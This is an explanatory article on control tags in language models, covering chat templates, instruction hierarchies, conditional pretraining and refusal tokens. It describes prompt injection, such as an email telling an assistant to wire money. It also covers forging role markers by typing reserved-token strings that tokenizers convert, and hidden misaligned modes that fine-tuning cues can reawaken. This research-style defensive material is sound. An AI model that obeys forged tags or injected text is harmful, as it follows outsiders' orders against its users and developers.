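# Control tags for steering language models: how reliable they are when reordered, reworded or forged

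## What control tags are and how a language model reads them

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every fragment that might come next. The software around it draws one fragment, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A control tag is a marker in or beside the model's input that selects or limits what the model writes. It may name the type of text wanted, turn on a mode, or record who wrote the words that follow. Control tags are also called control codes, control tokens or special tokens, with small differences in meaning that rarely matter. Chat services add several to a user's question before sending it to the model.

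Control tags come from machine translation. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints* (2016), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch put a marker at the end of an English sentence to choose between the polite and the familiar German "you". In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016; journal version 2017), Johnson, Schuster and colleagues put a marker at the start of the sentence to name the target language, which let a single model translate between many languages with no change to its architecture.

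### From characters to probabilities

A language model receives text as a list of integers rather than characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (common words, or pieces of rarer ones) and replaces each with its token id, which is its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most entries in the vocabulary are bits of ordinary language. A few are reserved tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as entries that carry structure in place of linguistic content. One marks the start of a sequence, another its end, and another the start of a user's turn. In OpenAI's guide to the input format of its gpt-oss models, the marker that opens a message has the id 200006. One worked example in the guide begins 200005, 35644, 200008, which is an ordinary word between two reserved tokens, all in the same list.

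Each id then selects an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model has learned for that token and looks up whenever the id occurs. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, set out the rest of the procedure for a model that they trained on text with tags in front. Each token becomes 1,280 numbers, the sum of its learned embedding and a second vector that depends only on where the token stands. Forty-eight layers of computation follow. In every layer each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors before it, so a tag at the front can leave a trace in everything after it. At the end the model turns the last vector into a score for each of roughly 250,000 vocabulary entries. If sᵢ is the score of entry i, the probability that it comes next is, in the simplest case,

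p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A tag works by changing these scores. In the German example, suppose the only possible words are polite *Sie*, with an invented score of 1, and familiar *du*, with an invented score of 2. The formula then gives *Sie* a probability of 27%. If the polite tag raises the score of *Sie* to 4, its probability rises to 88%. But the rest of the sentence also affects the scores. If something in the English raises the score of *du* to 6, the probability of *Sie* falls to 12%, even with the tag in place. Sennrich and colleagues saw this happen when their system translated "You foolish boy" with the familiar pronoun regardless of the tag, so they described their tags as soft constraints.

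The same point has a compact notation. A model without tags learns the probability of a text x as a product, one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The upright bar means "given". With a tag c the product becomes

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

The tag appears to the right of the conditioning bar in every factor, including the first, where an untagged model has no text to condition on. An untagged model can still write a product review if the text so far looks like one, because it infers the kind of text from the words. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Steerable by Design* that this inference "belongs to whoever writes the context". A few sentences in the style of another source may be enough to change it. In theory, a model that is given a tag doesn't have to guess.

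### Where the meaning comes from

A language model has to learn what a control tag means during training. A newly added token starts with an arbitrary embedding, so there is no reason a politeness tag would make a model choose *Sie* over *du* before the model has been trained on it. *Document Sub-structure in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), which tags sentences with their topic, adds the tags to the vocabulary as normal tokens and relies on the model to associate each one with the words of its topic.

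A model learns to associate a tag with a kind of output from paired examples. Sennrich and colleagues had 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles in English and German. Rules based on German pronouns and verb forms labelled 0.48 million of the pairs polite and 1.09 million informal, and the researchers added the matching tag to the English side about half of the time. They left the rest untagged so that the system would still work without a tag. They also put random tags on half of the neutral sentences, in which the rules had found no form of address, so the system could learn that a tag sometimes predicts nothing. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct next word more probable, and a tag gains influence only to the extent that it helps predict that word.

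Chat models get their markers in the same way. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, a formatter adds the markers to every example conversation, both when Google trains its Gemma models to follow instructions and when people use them. The general name for training on text with attached labels is conditional training.

### Attributes, roles and modes

An attribute tag names a property of the text to be written, such as its topic, quality, source or safety. Keskar and colleagues gave their model the opening words "A knife" with two different tags. With the tag Horror, it wrote about a scream and a handle pulled through a hole. With Reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0.

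A role tag shows whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Before the model writes anything, the software adds the tokens that open an assistant's message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most openly available models, warns that without these tokens the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Mode switches select a way of working. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a single reserved token that, when placed in the system instruction, turns on a thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For gpt-oss, OpenAI uses ordinary words instead, with the line "Reasoning: high" in the system message. Neither form is a strict on/off control. Google notes that its larger Gemma 4 models occasionally produce thoughts with the mode off. The distinction between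 a tag and an instruction is also blurred, since Google found that a plain request to think less cut the thinking by about 20%, although it had never trained the models for a low setting.

A language model processes all these tags in the same way, using ids, embeddings and scores. But a role tag's failure can be more serious than an attribute tag's, because it can lead the model to follow orders from the wrong person rather than just write in the wrong style.

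### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template is a fixed set of rules for turning this list into one sequence of tokens with role tags. The rules vary between models, even those that share a base model. In its guide, Hugging Face describes two models built on Mistral-7B, one that uses markers around the user's messages and another that uses a tag to identify each speaker. It warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

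OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence starts with a system message that contains the date and the reasoning level. The developer message after it contains a description of a weather tool and an instruction to use a friendly tone. The next four messages are the user's question, the model's private note that it needs the tool, its call to the tool, and the tool's reply (sunny, 20 degrees). The seventh is an assistant message with only its opening marker, and the model fills in the content. All seven messages form one sequence of numbers. In each message, one reserved token marks the beginning and another marks where the content starts, but the role name between them is an ordinary word, so the reserved token alone does not identify the speaker.

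Several people can write parts of such a sequence. The developer of an application writes the developer message and describes the tools. According to OpenAI's reference for programmers, the model should follow these instructions regardless of what the user sends. The user writes the user messages. Assistant messages are "presumed" to come from the model's earlier output, according to the same reference. OpenAI has to presume this because the developer's program can send earlier replies back with each request. Hugging Face also documents a setting that lets a developer write the first words of the model's reply and have the model finish it.

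Tool messages are the most exposed to attack, because a tool may return a web page or email written by a stranger, who doesn't need an account with the service. When messages conflict, OpenAI gives priority to the system role, then developer, user, assistant and tool. Such a ranking is usually called an instruction hierarchy. It is meant to prevent prompt injection, in which text the model reads gets it to follow an outsider's instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that tells the assistant reading it to wire money to a given account.

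### One token or several

The hierarchy depends on the model being able to tell where each message begins and ends. But the documentation shows each boundary marker as a string of characters, which anyone can type into a message or a web page. A forged tag is a control tag, or an imitation of one, that comes from a party with no right to set it.

The tokenizer then determines what the model receives. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) examine the marker that opens a turn in Qwen3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. The tokenizer can turn the marker's twelve characters into one reserved token, with the embedding that the model met at every genuine turn during its chat training, or into six ordinary tokens of the kind that make up any other text. Both versions decode to identical text, so they look the same in a log of the conversation. Whoever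 runs the server, not the person who typed the characters, chooses between them, because the tokenizer runs on the server.

Edelman and colleagues say modern systems normally use the second treatment, in which only the template can introduce a reserved token and the same characters in a message become plain text. But Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found that models often don't work this way by default. From the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, they examined the 256 that had a chat template, at least one marker of this sort and a tokenizer that loaded safely. All 256 converted a marker typed into a message into its reserved id by default. This happens because the tokenizer looks for the markers' spellings in a table before it does anything else, and it uses the same procedure for the template and the messages inside it. An option can switch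 the conversion off, but it has gaps.

The two accounts may not conflict. Yang and colleagues audited files that anyone can download, while a company that keeps its tokenizer behind an interface could well behave as Edelman and colleagues say. But tokens are reserved only by convention, which someone has to enforce.

### Four tests of reliable control

When developers call a tag reliable they may have quite different things in mind. It helps to separate four.

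1. The tag works when it is present.
2. It keeps working when somebody reorders the tags or moves them.
3. It tolerates rewording.
4. Nobody else's text can usurp it.

The rate at which a model follows a tag means little without knowing what the model does when the tag is absent. Sennrich and colleagues translated 2,000 sentences containing "you". With no tag, 351 came out polite. With the polite tag, 1,728 were polite, 208 neutral and 64 informal. The tag gave strong but incomplete control, and whether the failures matter depends on the use. Sixty-four informal pronouns would be a nuisance in film subtitles, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in a tag that separates a bank customer's orders from a stranger's email.

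Reordering is a fair test because a model like CTRL adds a vector for position to each token's vector before any other processing. The same tag therefore gives the model different input in second place than in fortieth, and training may have covered only one of those positions. The effect can be large. In *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) moved the target-language tag from the source sentence to the translation, and on one dataset the BLEU score for language pairs absent from training fell from 16.0 to 10.4. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

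Rewording a tag can mean writing it slightly differently or using a tag that training never included. A reserved token permits no variation, because a different spelling produces different token ids. A tag in ordinary words, such as OpenAI's line about reasoning, might have paraphrases that work as well, but each needs checking. Castillo and colleagues observe that developers who choose a small set of tags before training and later want another have to start the training again.

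The fourth test adds an attacker and is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model follows instructions that the attacker inserted. A tag can pass the other three tests and fail this one, because a model that obeys the tag wherever it appears may also obey it in a web page. Tolerance for rewording also makes forgery harder to resist, since a model that accepts a developer's near-copy of a tag will tend to accept the same near-copy from an attacker, unless something other than the wording shows who wrote it.

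## The view that tags work if they are trained in

A control tag gains its influence in training, by helping the model predict text. One view is that a model will therefore follow a tag in nearly every setting if it saw the tag beside the same kind of text in millions of examples, and that when a tag fails, the model probably saw it too rarely or too late in training. This view predicts that a tag will work better if it is included from the start of training than if a developer adds it at the end, which researchers can test.

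The start of training here means pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. The end means fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, often questions with answers to imitate.

### Tags that record where a text came from

An early example is CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019. Its tags recorded the source of each piece of training text, so nobody had to label the text by hand. The 140 gigabytes of text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, translated parliamentary records and posts from 45 sections of Reddit. The researchers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's tag at the start of every sequence, so CTRL never trained on untagged text.

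Training then lowered the following loss, summed over all sequences, with c again standing for the tag:

L(x, c) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

Each term in the loss is large when the model gave the real next token a low probability. The tag can lower the loss most at the beginning of a sequence, before the text itself reveals its source.

CTRL also responded to tags and combinations of tags that were not in its training data. Documents from one web collection began with their web addresses, and the trained model could take an invented address and write text that suited the site, subject or date it implied. When the researchers combined the tag for a diet forum with the tags for English-German translation, the output stayed coherent over several translated lines, although the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. Keskar and colleagues illustrate these results with sample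 passages, which show that a trained tag can steer a model but don't measure how often it succeeds.

### Good text and bad text

Four years later, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) reported rates in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which used tags to keep a model from copying the faults of its training data. They cite earlier evidence that deleting the faulty text makes a model considerably less capable, so they kept the text, labelled it, and asked the model only for good text. They tested this on three faults: toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, Python's style guide. The procedure has five steps.

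1. A program cuts each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and single lines in code.
2. A scorer rates every segment. For toxicity it is a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For the other faults it counts personal details or style violations per character.
3. The program compares the score with a threshold. It puts a reserved "good" token before each segment that passes and a "bad" token before each one that fails, except that it leaves 1% of segments bare.
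4. The model trains on the whole sequence, labels included.
5. At generation, the software begins with the good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

The thresholds were strict. Korbak and colleagues list 0.00056 for toxicity, evidently the highest probability of toxicity the classifier could give a sentence that still counted as good. For the other two faults the threshold was zero, so a single phone number or style error made a segment bad.

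The last step, blocking the bad token, is needed because the fourth teaches the model to predict labels as well as words. Without the block, the model might write a bad token after a rude sentence and then continue in the same style. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers also blocked the good token, since labels should not appear in finished prose. For code, they let the model write a good token before each new line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

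The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Each model generated 4,096 samples. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and about thirteen times lower, at 0.0011, after conditional training, and it was still falling when training ended. However, the classifier that labelled the training text also graded the output, so the result shows how well the model learned that classifier's definition of toxicity, including its errors.

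The improvement came with little loss of ability, at least in prose. As a rough measure, the researchers calculated how much less probable text written by GPT-3, a much larger model, was under their own models than under GPT-3. They ran the same tests on four other ways of using the scores, including deleting low-scoring documents and training the model to make bad segments improbable. No alternative beat conditional training on both behaviour and closeness to GPT-3 on any of the three tasks. The tagged models were also slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. On a test of writing working Python functions, however, conditional training did worse than ordinary training and no better than deletion.

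Korbak and colleagues then attacked their models. An older OpenAI model wrote prompts designed to bring out a given fault, a program scored how bad the replies were, and the most effective prompts became examples for the next round. In every test, the good token preceded the hostile prompt and the software blocked the bad token. After ten rounds, the average score for toxicity and personal information was still up to ten times lower than for ordinary models, but it had risen in every round and showed no sign of levelling off.

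Results for the single most damaging prompts were more mixed. For toxicity, the worst prompt the search found against the ordinary model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. But the tagged model scored higher than the ordinary one for personal information (0.058 compared with 0.036) and code style (0.71 compared with 0.41). A trained tag seems to move the average much more dependably than it limits the worst case, which may be what matters for a safety measure.

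The same study tested the prediction about early training. On personal information, a model trained with labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, one with labels only in the second half scored 0.0018, and one with labels only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. It also took ten rounds of attack to bring the first model to a score that a late-trained model reached after one. These results fit the view well, but they can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of seeing more labelled text, because a model that starts earlier also sees more of it.

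### Web addresses, and then nothing

CTRL's training text always had a tag, and that of Korbak and colleagues' models nearly always did. This is awkward in practice because most users will not supply one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem and proposed a way to avoid it, called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the domain of each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document. The last 10% uses plain documents. Only the document's own tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to use the addresses without learning to write them.

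The main experiments used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the average score over ten tests of knowledge and common sense. Unless marked otherwise, training ended with the plain 10% and the test questions had no address.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| No addresses, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 56.7 |
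| MeCo, invented address added to each test | 57.2 |
| Addresses throughout, no plain text at the end | 50.3 |
| 90% with addresses and 10% plain, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Plain text for the last 20% | 56.8 |
| Plain text for the last 30% | 56.2 |
| Full address of each page | 56.8 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Random string in place of each domain | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |

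MeCo matched a model trained on 50% more text. The benefit was smaller at 600 million parameters (0.2 points) than at 3 billion or 8 billion (0.6 points each), and it also appeared with two other collections of web text. Each row comes from a single run. Gao and colleagues estimated the noise by repeating the last tenth of the ordinary run with three different sets of data, and found that the average varied by 0.1 points. This estimate excludes variation from the first nine tenths of training, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points between rows mean little, but the one-point gain is probably real.

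In the row at 50.3, a model that always had addresses in training lost more than five points when they were missing. On one set of science questions, its score fell from 42.7 to 28.8. A final stretch of training without tags removed the loss completely. Training a tag in can thus make a model rely on it, so developers also have to train the model to work without it. Sennrich and colleagues had left about half of their labelled sentences untagged for the same reason.

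Most surprisingly, the random strings helped as much as real names, even though they only indicated which documents came from the same site. The address ending, which groups millions of unrelated pages together, helped less, and so did a version that kept only the most common domains and marked the rest as unknown. Topics written by another model did about as well as addresses, but producing them took some 1,500 hours of processor time, about as much as training the model itself. Gao and colleagues conclude that the label's main function is to group documents. They suggest that either the model learns which groups are worth more attention, or the grouping helps it to organise its training text.

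The researchers separately tested whether an address can steer the finished model. They made up an address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and did not try alternatives to find the best one. The invented addresses raised an ordinary model's score from 55.7 to 55.8 and the MeCo model's from 56.7 to 57.2. The half-point gain is modest, but the ordinary model gained almost nothing, as the trained-in view predicts.

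The address made more difference when the model was given no worked examples. On a set of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address also cut the toxicity of the model's free writing severalfold, even though Wikipedia, the most common domain in the collection, supplied only about 0.25% of the documents and the model had since been trained on 16 billion tokens without addresses. Wikipedia's address reduced the ordinary model's toxicity too, but by less. Web pages mention Wikipedia often enough that any model will have learned something about what the name implies.

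### A tag for the model to steer away from

In all of these methods the software sets a tag and the model follows it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to predict a tag that means "potentially unsafe content", which is used as an alarm. Classifiers first rated the training text for harm. A program then inserted the tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and left safe text untagged. The model learned to predict the tag along with the rest of the text, so the probability it assigns to the tag at any point serves as an estimate of how dangerous the text has become. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well than 5%.

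A procedure called Safe Beam Search makes use of that estimate. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers going at once and retains the most probable. The safe version adds a check at every step:

1. The software extends each partial answer with its most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended answer y it asks the model for p(tag | y), the probability that the warning tag would come next.
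3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values.
4. From the remainder it keeps the most probable, as usual.

The tag never has to appear in the text, and neither the user nor the developer has to write it. However, the check only ranks candidates against each other, so it always keeps half of them and discards the rest, even if all are harmless or all are dangerous.

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and combined the tag with other measures. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the risks, and they added essays on why certain acts are wrong and dialogues in which an assistant refuses. They measured the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model carried out. Every model looked almost perfect right after safety fine-tuning, so they fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics, which is harmless in itself but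 tends to weaken safety training, and repeated the test.

With unaltered web text, the rate after the mathematics was 38.8%. Training only on the safest text made it worse, at 43.8%, presumably because a model that has never read anything harmful has not learned to recognise it. Rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the essays lowered it to 20.0%. Adding the tag lowered it to about 8%, though some of that last drop may be due to the beam search rather than the tag.

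When the researchers left the tag out of pretraining and introduced it only in fine-tuning, the failure rate was about 30%. They treat the gap between 8% and 30% as proof that such a tag has to come early. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of tagging early, because the late-tagged model had standard pretraining and so apparently lacked the rewritten passages and the essays. It is fairer to compare 30% with the 38.8% for the unaltered data, and 8% with 20.0%. Measured this way, a late tag removed about a quarter of the failures and an early one more than half, which still favours early training.

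Several of the same researchers later varied when the safety measures began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained three models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens before introducing the measures. A fourth model was trained only on safe text. With Safe Beam Search, introducing the measures immediately gave the lowest attack success rates on ordinary harmful requests, both before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. With standard decoding, which samples from the most likely next tokens, the models that started the measures at 20% or 60% were safest before fine-tuning, and the 20% model was safest afterwards.

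A plausible reason for the difference is that Safe Beam Search depends on the link between tag and harm, which strengthens with every example, whereas standard decoding does not use the tag and so gains nothing directly from a stronger link. A simple classifier could indeed tell safe from unsafe text most easily inside the models that had the tag from the start. Sam and colleagues speculate that with standard decoding, a model benefits from learning general language first. But even with Safe Beam Search, the earliest start was not always best. The models that started at 20% or 60% were better at resisting strings of characters that a program had optimised to break each model. An early start also meant more safety text in total, as the researchers acknowledge, although more text did not consistently make a model safer.

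So the simple form of the view, that earlier training is always better, is too strong. Early training helps most when the software will use the tag.

### A tag at the start of the answer

Most developers can't afford pretraining, but they may not always need it. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Refusal Tokens*, in which Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. In the training data, they put a new "refuse" token before every refusal and a new "respond" token before every proper answer. The fine-tuned model begins by predicting one of the two tokens, and the rest of its answer usually matches that token.

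This gives the developer an adjustable control. Before the answer starts, the software reads the probability of the refuse token and inserts it if

p(refuse | conversation) > T

for a threshold T of the developer's choosing. A low T makes the model cautious and a high T makes it willing. Without such a token, a developer who wanted a different rate of refusal would have to change the mix of training examples and train again.

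The test set had 1,000 requests that a model should refuse, for reasons ranging from danger to missing information, and 379 that only appear to call for refusal. Training with the two tokens raised the F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940 before any adjustment to the threshold. F1 combines the share of the model's refusals that were correct with the share of requests needing refusal that it refused, and a perfect score is 1. Needless refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. When given the same request five times, the model made the same choice between refusing and answering for 87% of requests, up from 81%.

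Another version had a separate refusal token for each of five types of request. When the threshold T was set to 0.1 for the two types the model refused least often, F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946 and needless refusals stayed almost unchanged, at 11.9%. Applying the same threshold to the single refuse token raised needless refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens gave finer control, but each has to be included in the training data.

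Because the token comes before the answer, one can count how often the answer fails to match it. After a refuse token, the model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times, a failure rate of about 3%. After a respond token, it answered 277 times and refused 46 times, a failure rate of about 14%. Many of the 29 answers were defensible, such as when the model said it had no personal opinions on climate change and then described the scientific consensus. Even so, the model did not always follow a token that it was trained on and that came directly before its answer.

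This success is consistent with the poor results for late tags in *Safety Pretraining*. Jain and colleagues tested their model right after fine-tuning, whereas Maini and colleagues tested theirs after another round of training on an unrelated subject. Late tags may work well at first but lose their effect easily with further training. Jain and colleagues also warn that a user who managed to insert the respond token could use it to get round a refusal. They say users of a hosted service should not have access to the token.

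### The bad mode that remains

A drawback of conditional training on good and bad text is that a model must learn to write bad text to learn what the bad token means. Blocking the token removes one way of prompting bad text, but the model can still write it, and some other cue might trigger it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that this can happen in a related setting. They build on the earlier discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may start to behave badly in general, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether several remedies proposed by developers remove the problem or hide it.

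One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers had a model write recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were for fish. The fine-tuned model gave no harmful answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question was how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were harmful when the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, though neither prompt has anything to do with recipes.

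The effect was larger with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the fine-tuning data and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were harmful. The researchers then added a system message telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were harmful, as were 31.2% of the newer GPT-4.1's. Further fine-tuning on up to 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove the effect.

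Inoculation prompting is another remedy, and it is closer to a control tag. The developer adds a statement to the bad training examples saying that the behaviour is allowed or wanted, so that the model won't treat it as normal, and leaves the statement out when the model is in use. The models then behaved well on standard questions, but adding the statement back made the bad behaviour return. So did adding innocent statements of a similar form, including some that meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This is a problem for tags written in ordinary words, because a sentence that asks for good behaviour may resemble the one that labelled the bad behaviour.

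These experiments give only indirect evidence about conditional training, because none of them trains a model from scratch on text with both labels. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on a few thousand examples of one narrow fault. In the recipes, no label marked the poison, so the model could predict it only from the fish. Inoculation prompting labels only bad text, and when the model is used, the developer removes the label instead of asking for good text. A model like those Korbak and colleagues trained is trained on text about almost everything, with both labels, and is given an explicit request for good text when it writes. Its labels are also reserved tokens, which share no wording with each other or with anything a user would normally type.

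A short calculation shows how much protection such a label can give. Suppose that after some cue a share b of the training text is bad, and that the scorer mistakenly gives the good label to a share m of bad text while labelling all clean text correctly. A model that had learned this data perfectly would, after the cue and a good token, write bad text with probability

p(bad | cue, good) = b·m / (b·m + 1 − b)

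If m is 5% (an invented figure), the good token lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.05% after an everyday cue with b at 1%, and from 80% to about 17% after a hostile cue with b at 80%. The label helps in both cases, but it reduces the risk by a much smaller factor after the cue that an attacker would choose. If every example with the cue is bad, as with the fish recipes, the formula gives 100% for any m above zero, because the training data contains no clean text with that cue.

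The objection therefore holds for labels on narrow data, where the topic and the fault always occur together. It is weaker where the same topics occur with both labels, as in a large sample of the web. The closest to a direct test is the series of attacks by Korbak and colleagues, in which the good token kept the average score for bad output down, but hostile prompts steadily raised it. Mislabelled text cannot explain that rise, because the same classifier labelled the text and graded the output, so the models must also have learned the label imperfectly.

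Defenders of trained tags can also point to problems with the alternatives. A model with ordinary training has read the same bad text and has no label to set it apart. Removing the bad text did not help in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, and Sam and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their four. Dilution and later fine-tuning, which developers use with or without tags, left a hidden bad mode in the tests of Dubiński and colleagues. A label at least gives the developer a way to request the good mode. But a clean score on standard questions with the good token in place is weak evidence of how the model will respond to prompts that resemble the bad part of the training data, so a developer who relies on the token needs to test those as well.

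## The view that a tag is one clue among several

A second view is that a control tag is evidence about what kind of text comes next, which the model combines with the evidence in everything else it reads. The tag determines the kind of text that follows when the rest of the prompt is neutral, but is outweighed when the rest points strongly the other way. This view predicts the result of the attacks by Korbak and colleagues, in which the average score for bad output rose in every round even though the good token stood in front of every prompt. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applies the idea to role tags, calling the real tag "just one signal among many".

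The two views differ on what more training on tagged text achieves. If a tag is only one clue, a million examples in which the tag matches the text may teach the model very little about which to follow when they conflict.

### A sum over possible sources

Suppose that a model's training text came from several sources, such as a news agency and a gossip forum, each with its own habits. Anyone who knew the source of a text could predict the next word from that source's habits. Anyone who didn't know would have to average over the sources, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Write t for the text so far, c for the tag and s for a source. If the tag matters only as a sign of the source, the rules of probability give

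p(next | t, c) = Σₛ p(next | t, s) · p(s | t, c)

The first factor is the probability that source s would continue the text in this way. The second is the probability that s is the source, given both the text and the tag. The tag affects the prediction only through this second factor, which also depends on the text.

Bayes' rule shows how the two combine. With two sources, A and B, and a tag that depends only on the source, the odds between them are

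p(A | t, c) / p(B | t, c) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(c | A) / p(c | B)] × [p(t | A) / p(t | B)]

The last bracket is a product with one factor per sentence, so the tag multiplies the odds once and each sentence multiplies them again.

In an example with invented numbers, the two sources are equally common, and the news agency's tag is 50 times as likely to accompany agency text as forum text. Each sentence so far is three times as likely to come from the forum as from the agency. A certain slang word has a 10% chance of coming next in forum text and a 0.1% chance in agency text.

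| Forum-like sentences after the agency tag | Odds, agency to forum | Probability of agency | Probability of the slang word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 1 | 98% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 50 to 3 | 94% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 50 to 9 | 85% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 50 to 27 | 65% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 50 to 81 | 38% | 6.2% |

After four sentences, the forum is the more likely source, even though the tag has not changed. The slang word is already twelve times as likely after three sentences as after none. Making the tag a hundred times stronger, at 5,000 to 1, would only delay the forum becoming the more likely source from the fourth sentence to the eighth.

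The example exaggerates how fast the evidence adds up, because four sentences in the same style provide partly overlapping evidence. Bayes' rule describes what a language model would predict if it had learned its training data perfectly. Real models only approach that, and they don't work through the rule itself.

On this view, if a scorer wrongly gives the good label to 5% of bad text, the label favors good text by only 20 to 1, so a hostile prompt might outweigh it. But software attaches role tags and source tags, and they are practically never wrong in training. A tag that is never wrong has infinite odds, so no amount of text should outweigh it. If text does outweigh such a tag, the model must have failed to learn how reliable the tag is.

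### Why a model learns to neglect a tag

The loss function offers an explanation. At any given point in a text, the most that a tag can lower the loss on average is

saving = H(next | t) − H(next | t, c)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. If the text so far already reveals what the tag is, the two terms are equal and the saving is zero. The model can then ignore the tag at no cost. The training data also contains no case in which text and tag conflict, so nothing in it settles which of them should win.

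*FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) measured this problem in attribute tags. One task was to write headlines for news articles, with a tag specifying either a short headline (for phones) or a long one, divided at 55 characters. In principle any article can have either, but in the training data a classifier given only the article could predict whether its headline was short or long with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, as did articles containing phrases such as "usa today".

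The researchers trained BART, a small language model, on these articles with the length tag in front, then had it write a headline of each length for every article in a test set. When the tag matched the length of the article's real headline, 89.6% of the model's headlines had the requested length. When the tag specified the other length, only 64.1% did. The failure rate more than tripled, even though the articles had only weakly predicted headline length. Some of the gap may arise because some stories are hard to fit into 55 characters, but a tag that worked as a switch would not depend so much on the article.

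The remedy is to make the context useless for guessing the attribute, so that the model has to use the tag. Chai and colleagues tried two ways of doing it. The simpler is to resample the training data, giving each example the weight

w = 1 / p(attribute | context)

with the probability taken from a classifier. An article with the expected kind of headline, at a probability of 0.9, gets a weight of 1.1, and one with a surprising headline, at 0.1, gets a weight of 10. This helped only slightly on headlines and reduced the quality of the writing, probably because the training data now contained many copies of the same rare examples.

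The second method, feedback-aware self-training, or FAST, creates new examples in four steps.

1. Train a model with tags in the usual way.
2. Have it write a further output for each context with every tag that the original example did not have.
3. Check each new output with a classifier or a rule, and discard it if it lacks the attribute that the tag named.
4. Add the rest to the original data and train again.

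Every article can now appear with both a long and a short headline, and only the tag indicates which one the model should write. The researchers also tested the method on sentences in reviews of scientific papers, with tags for the sentence's purpose, and on search advertisements, with tags for the selling point. The first two columns of figures show how accurately a classifier could guess the attribute from the context in the training data. Random guessing would score 50% for headlines and 11% for the other two tasks.

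| Task | Guessed from context, before | After FAST | Output matches tag, before | After FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 80% | 59% | 78.0% | 82.5% |
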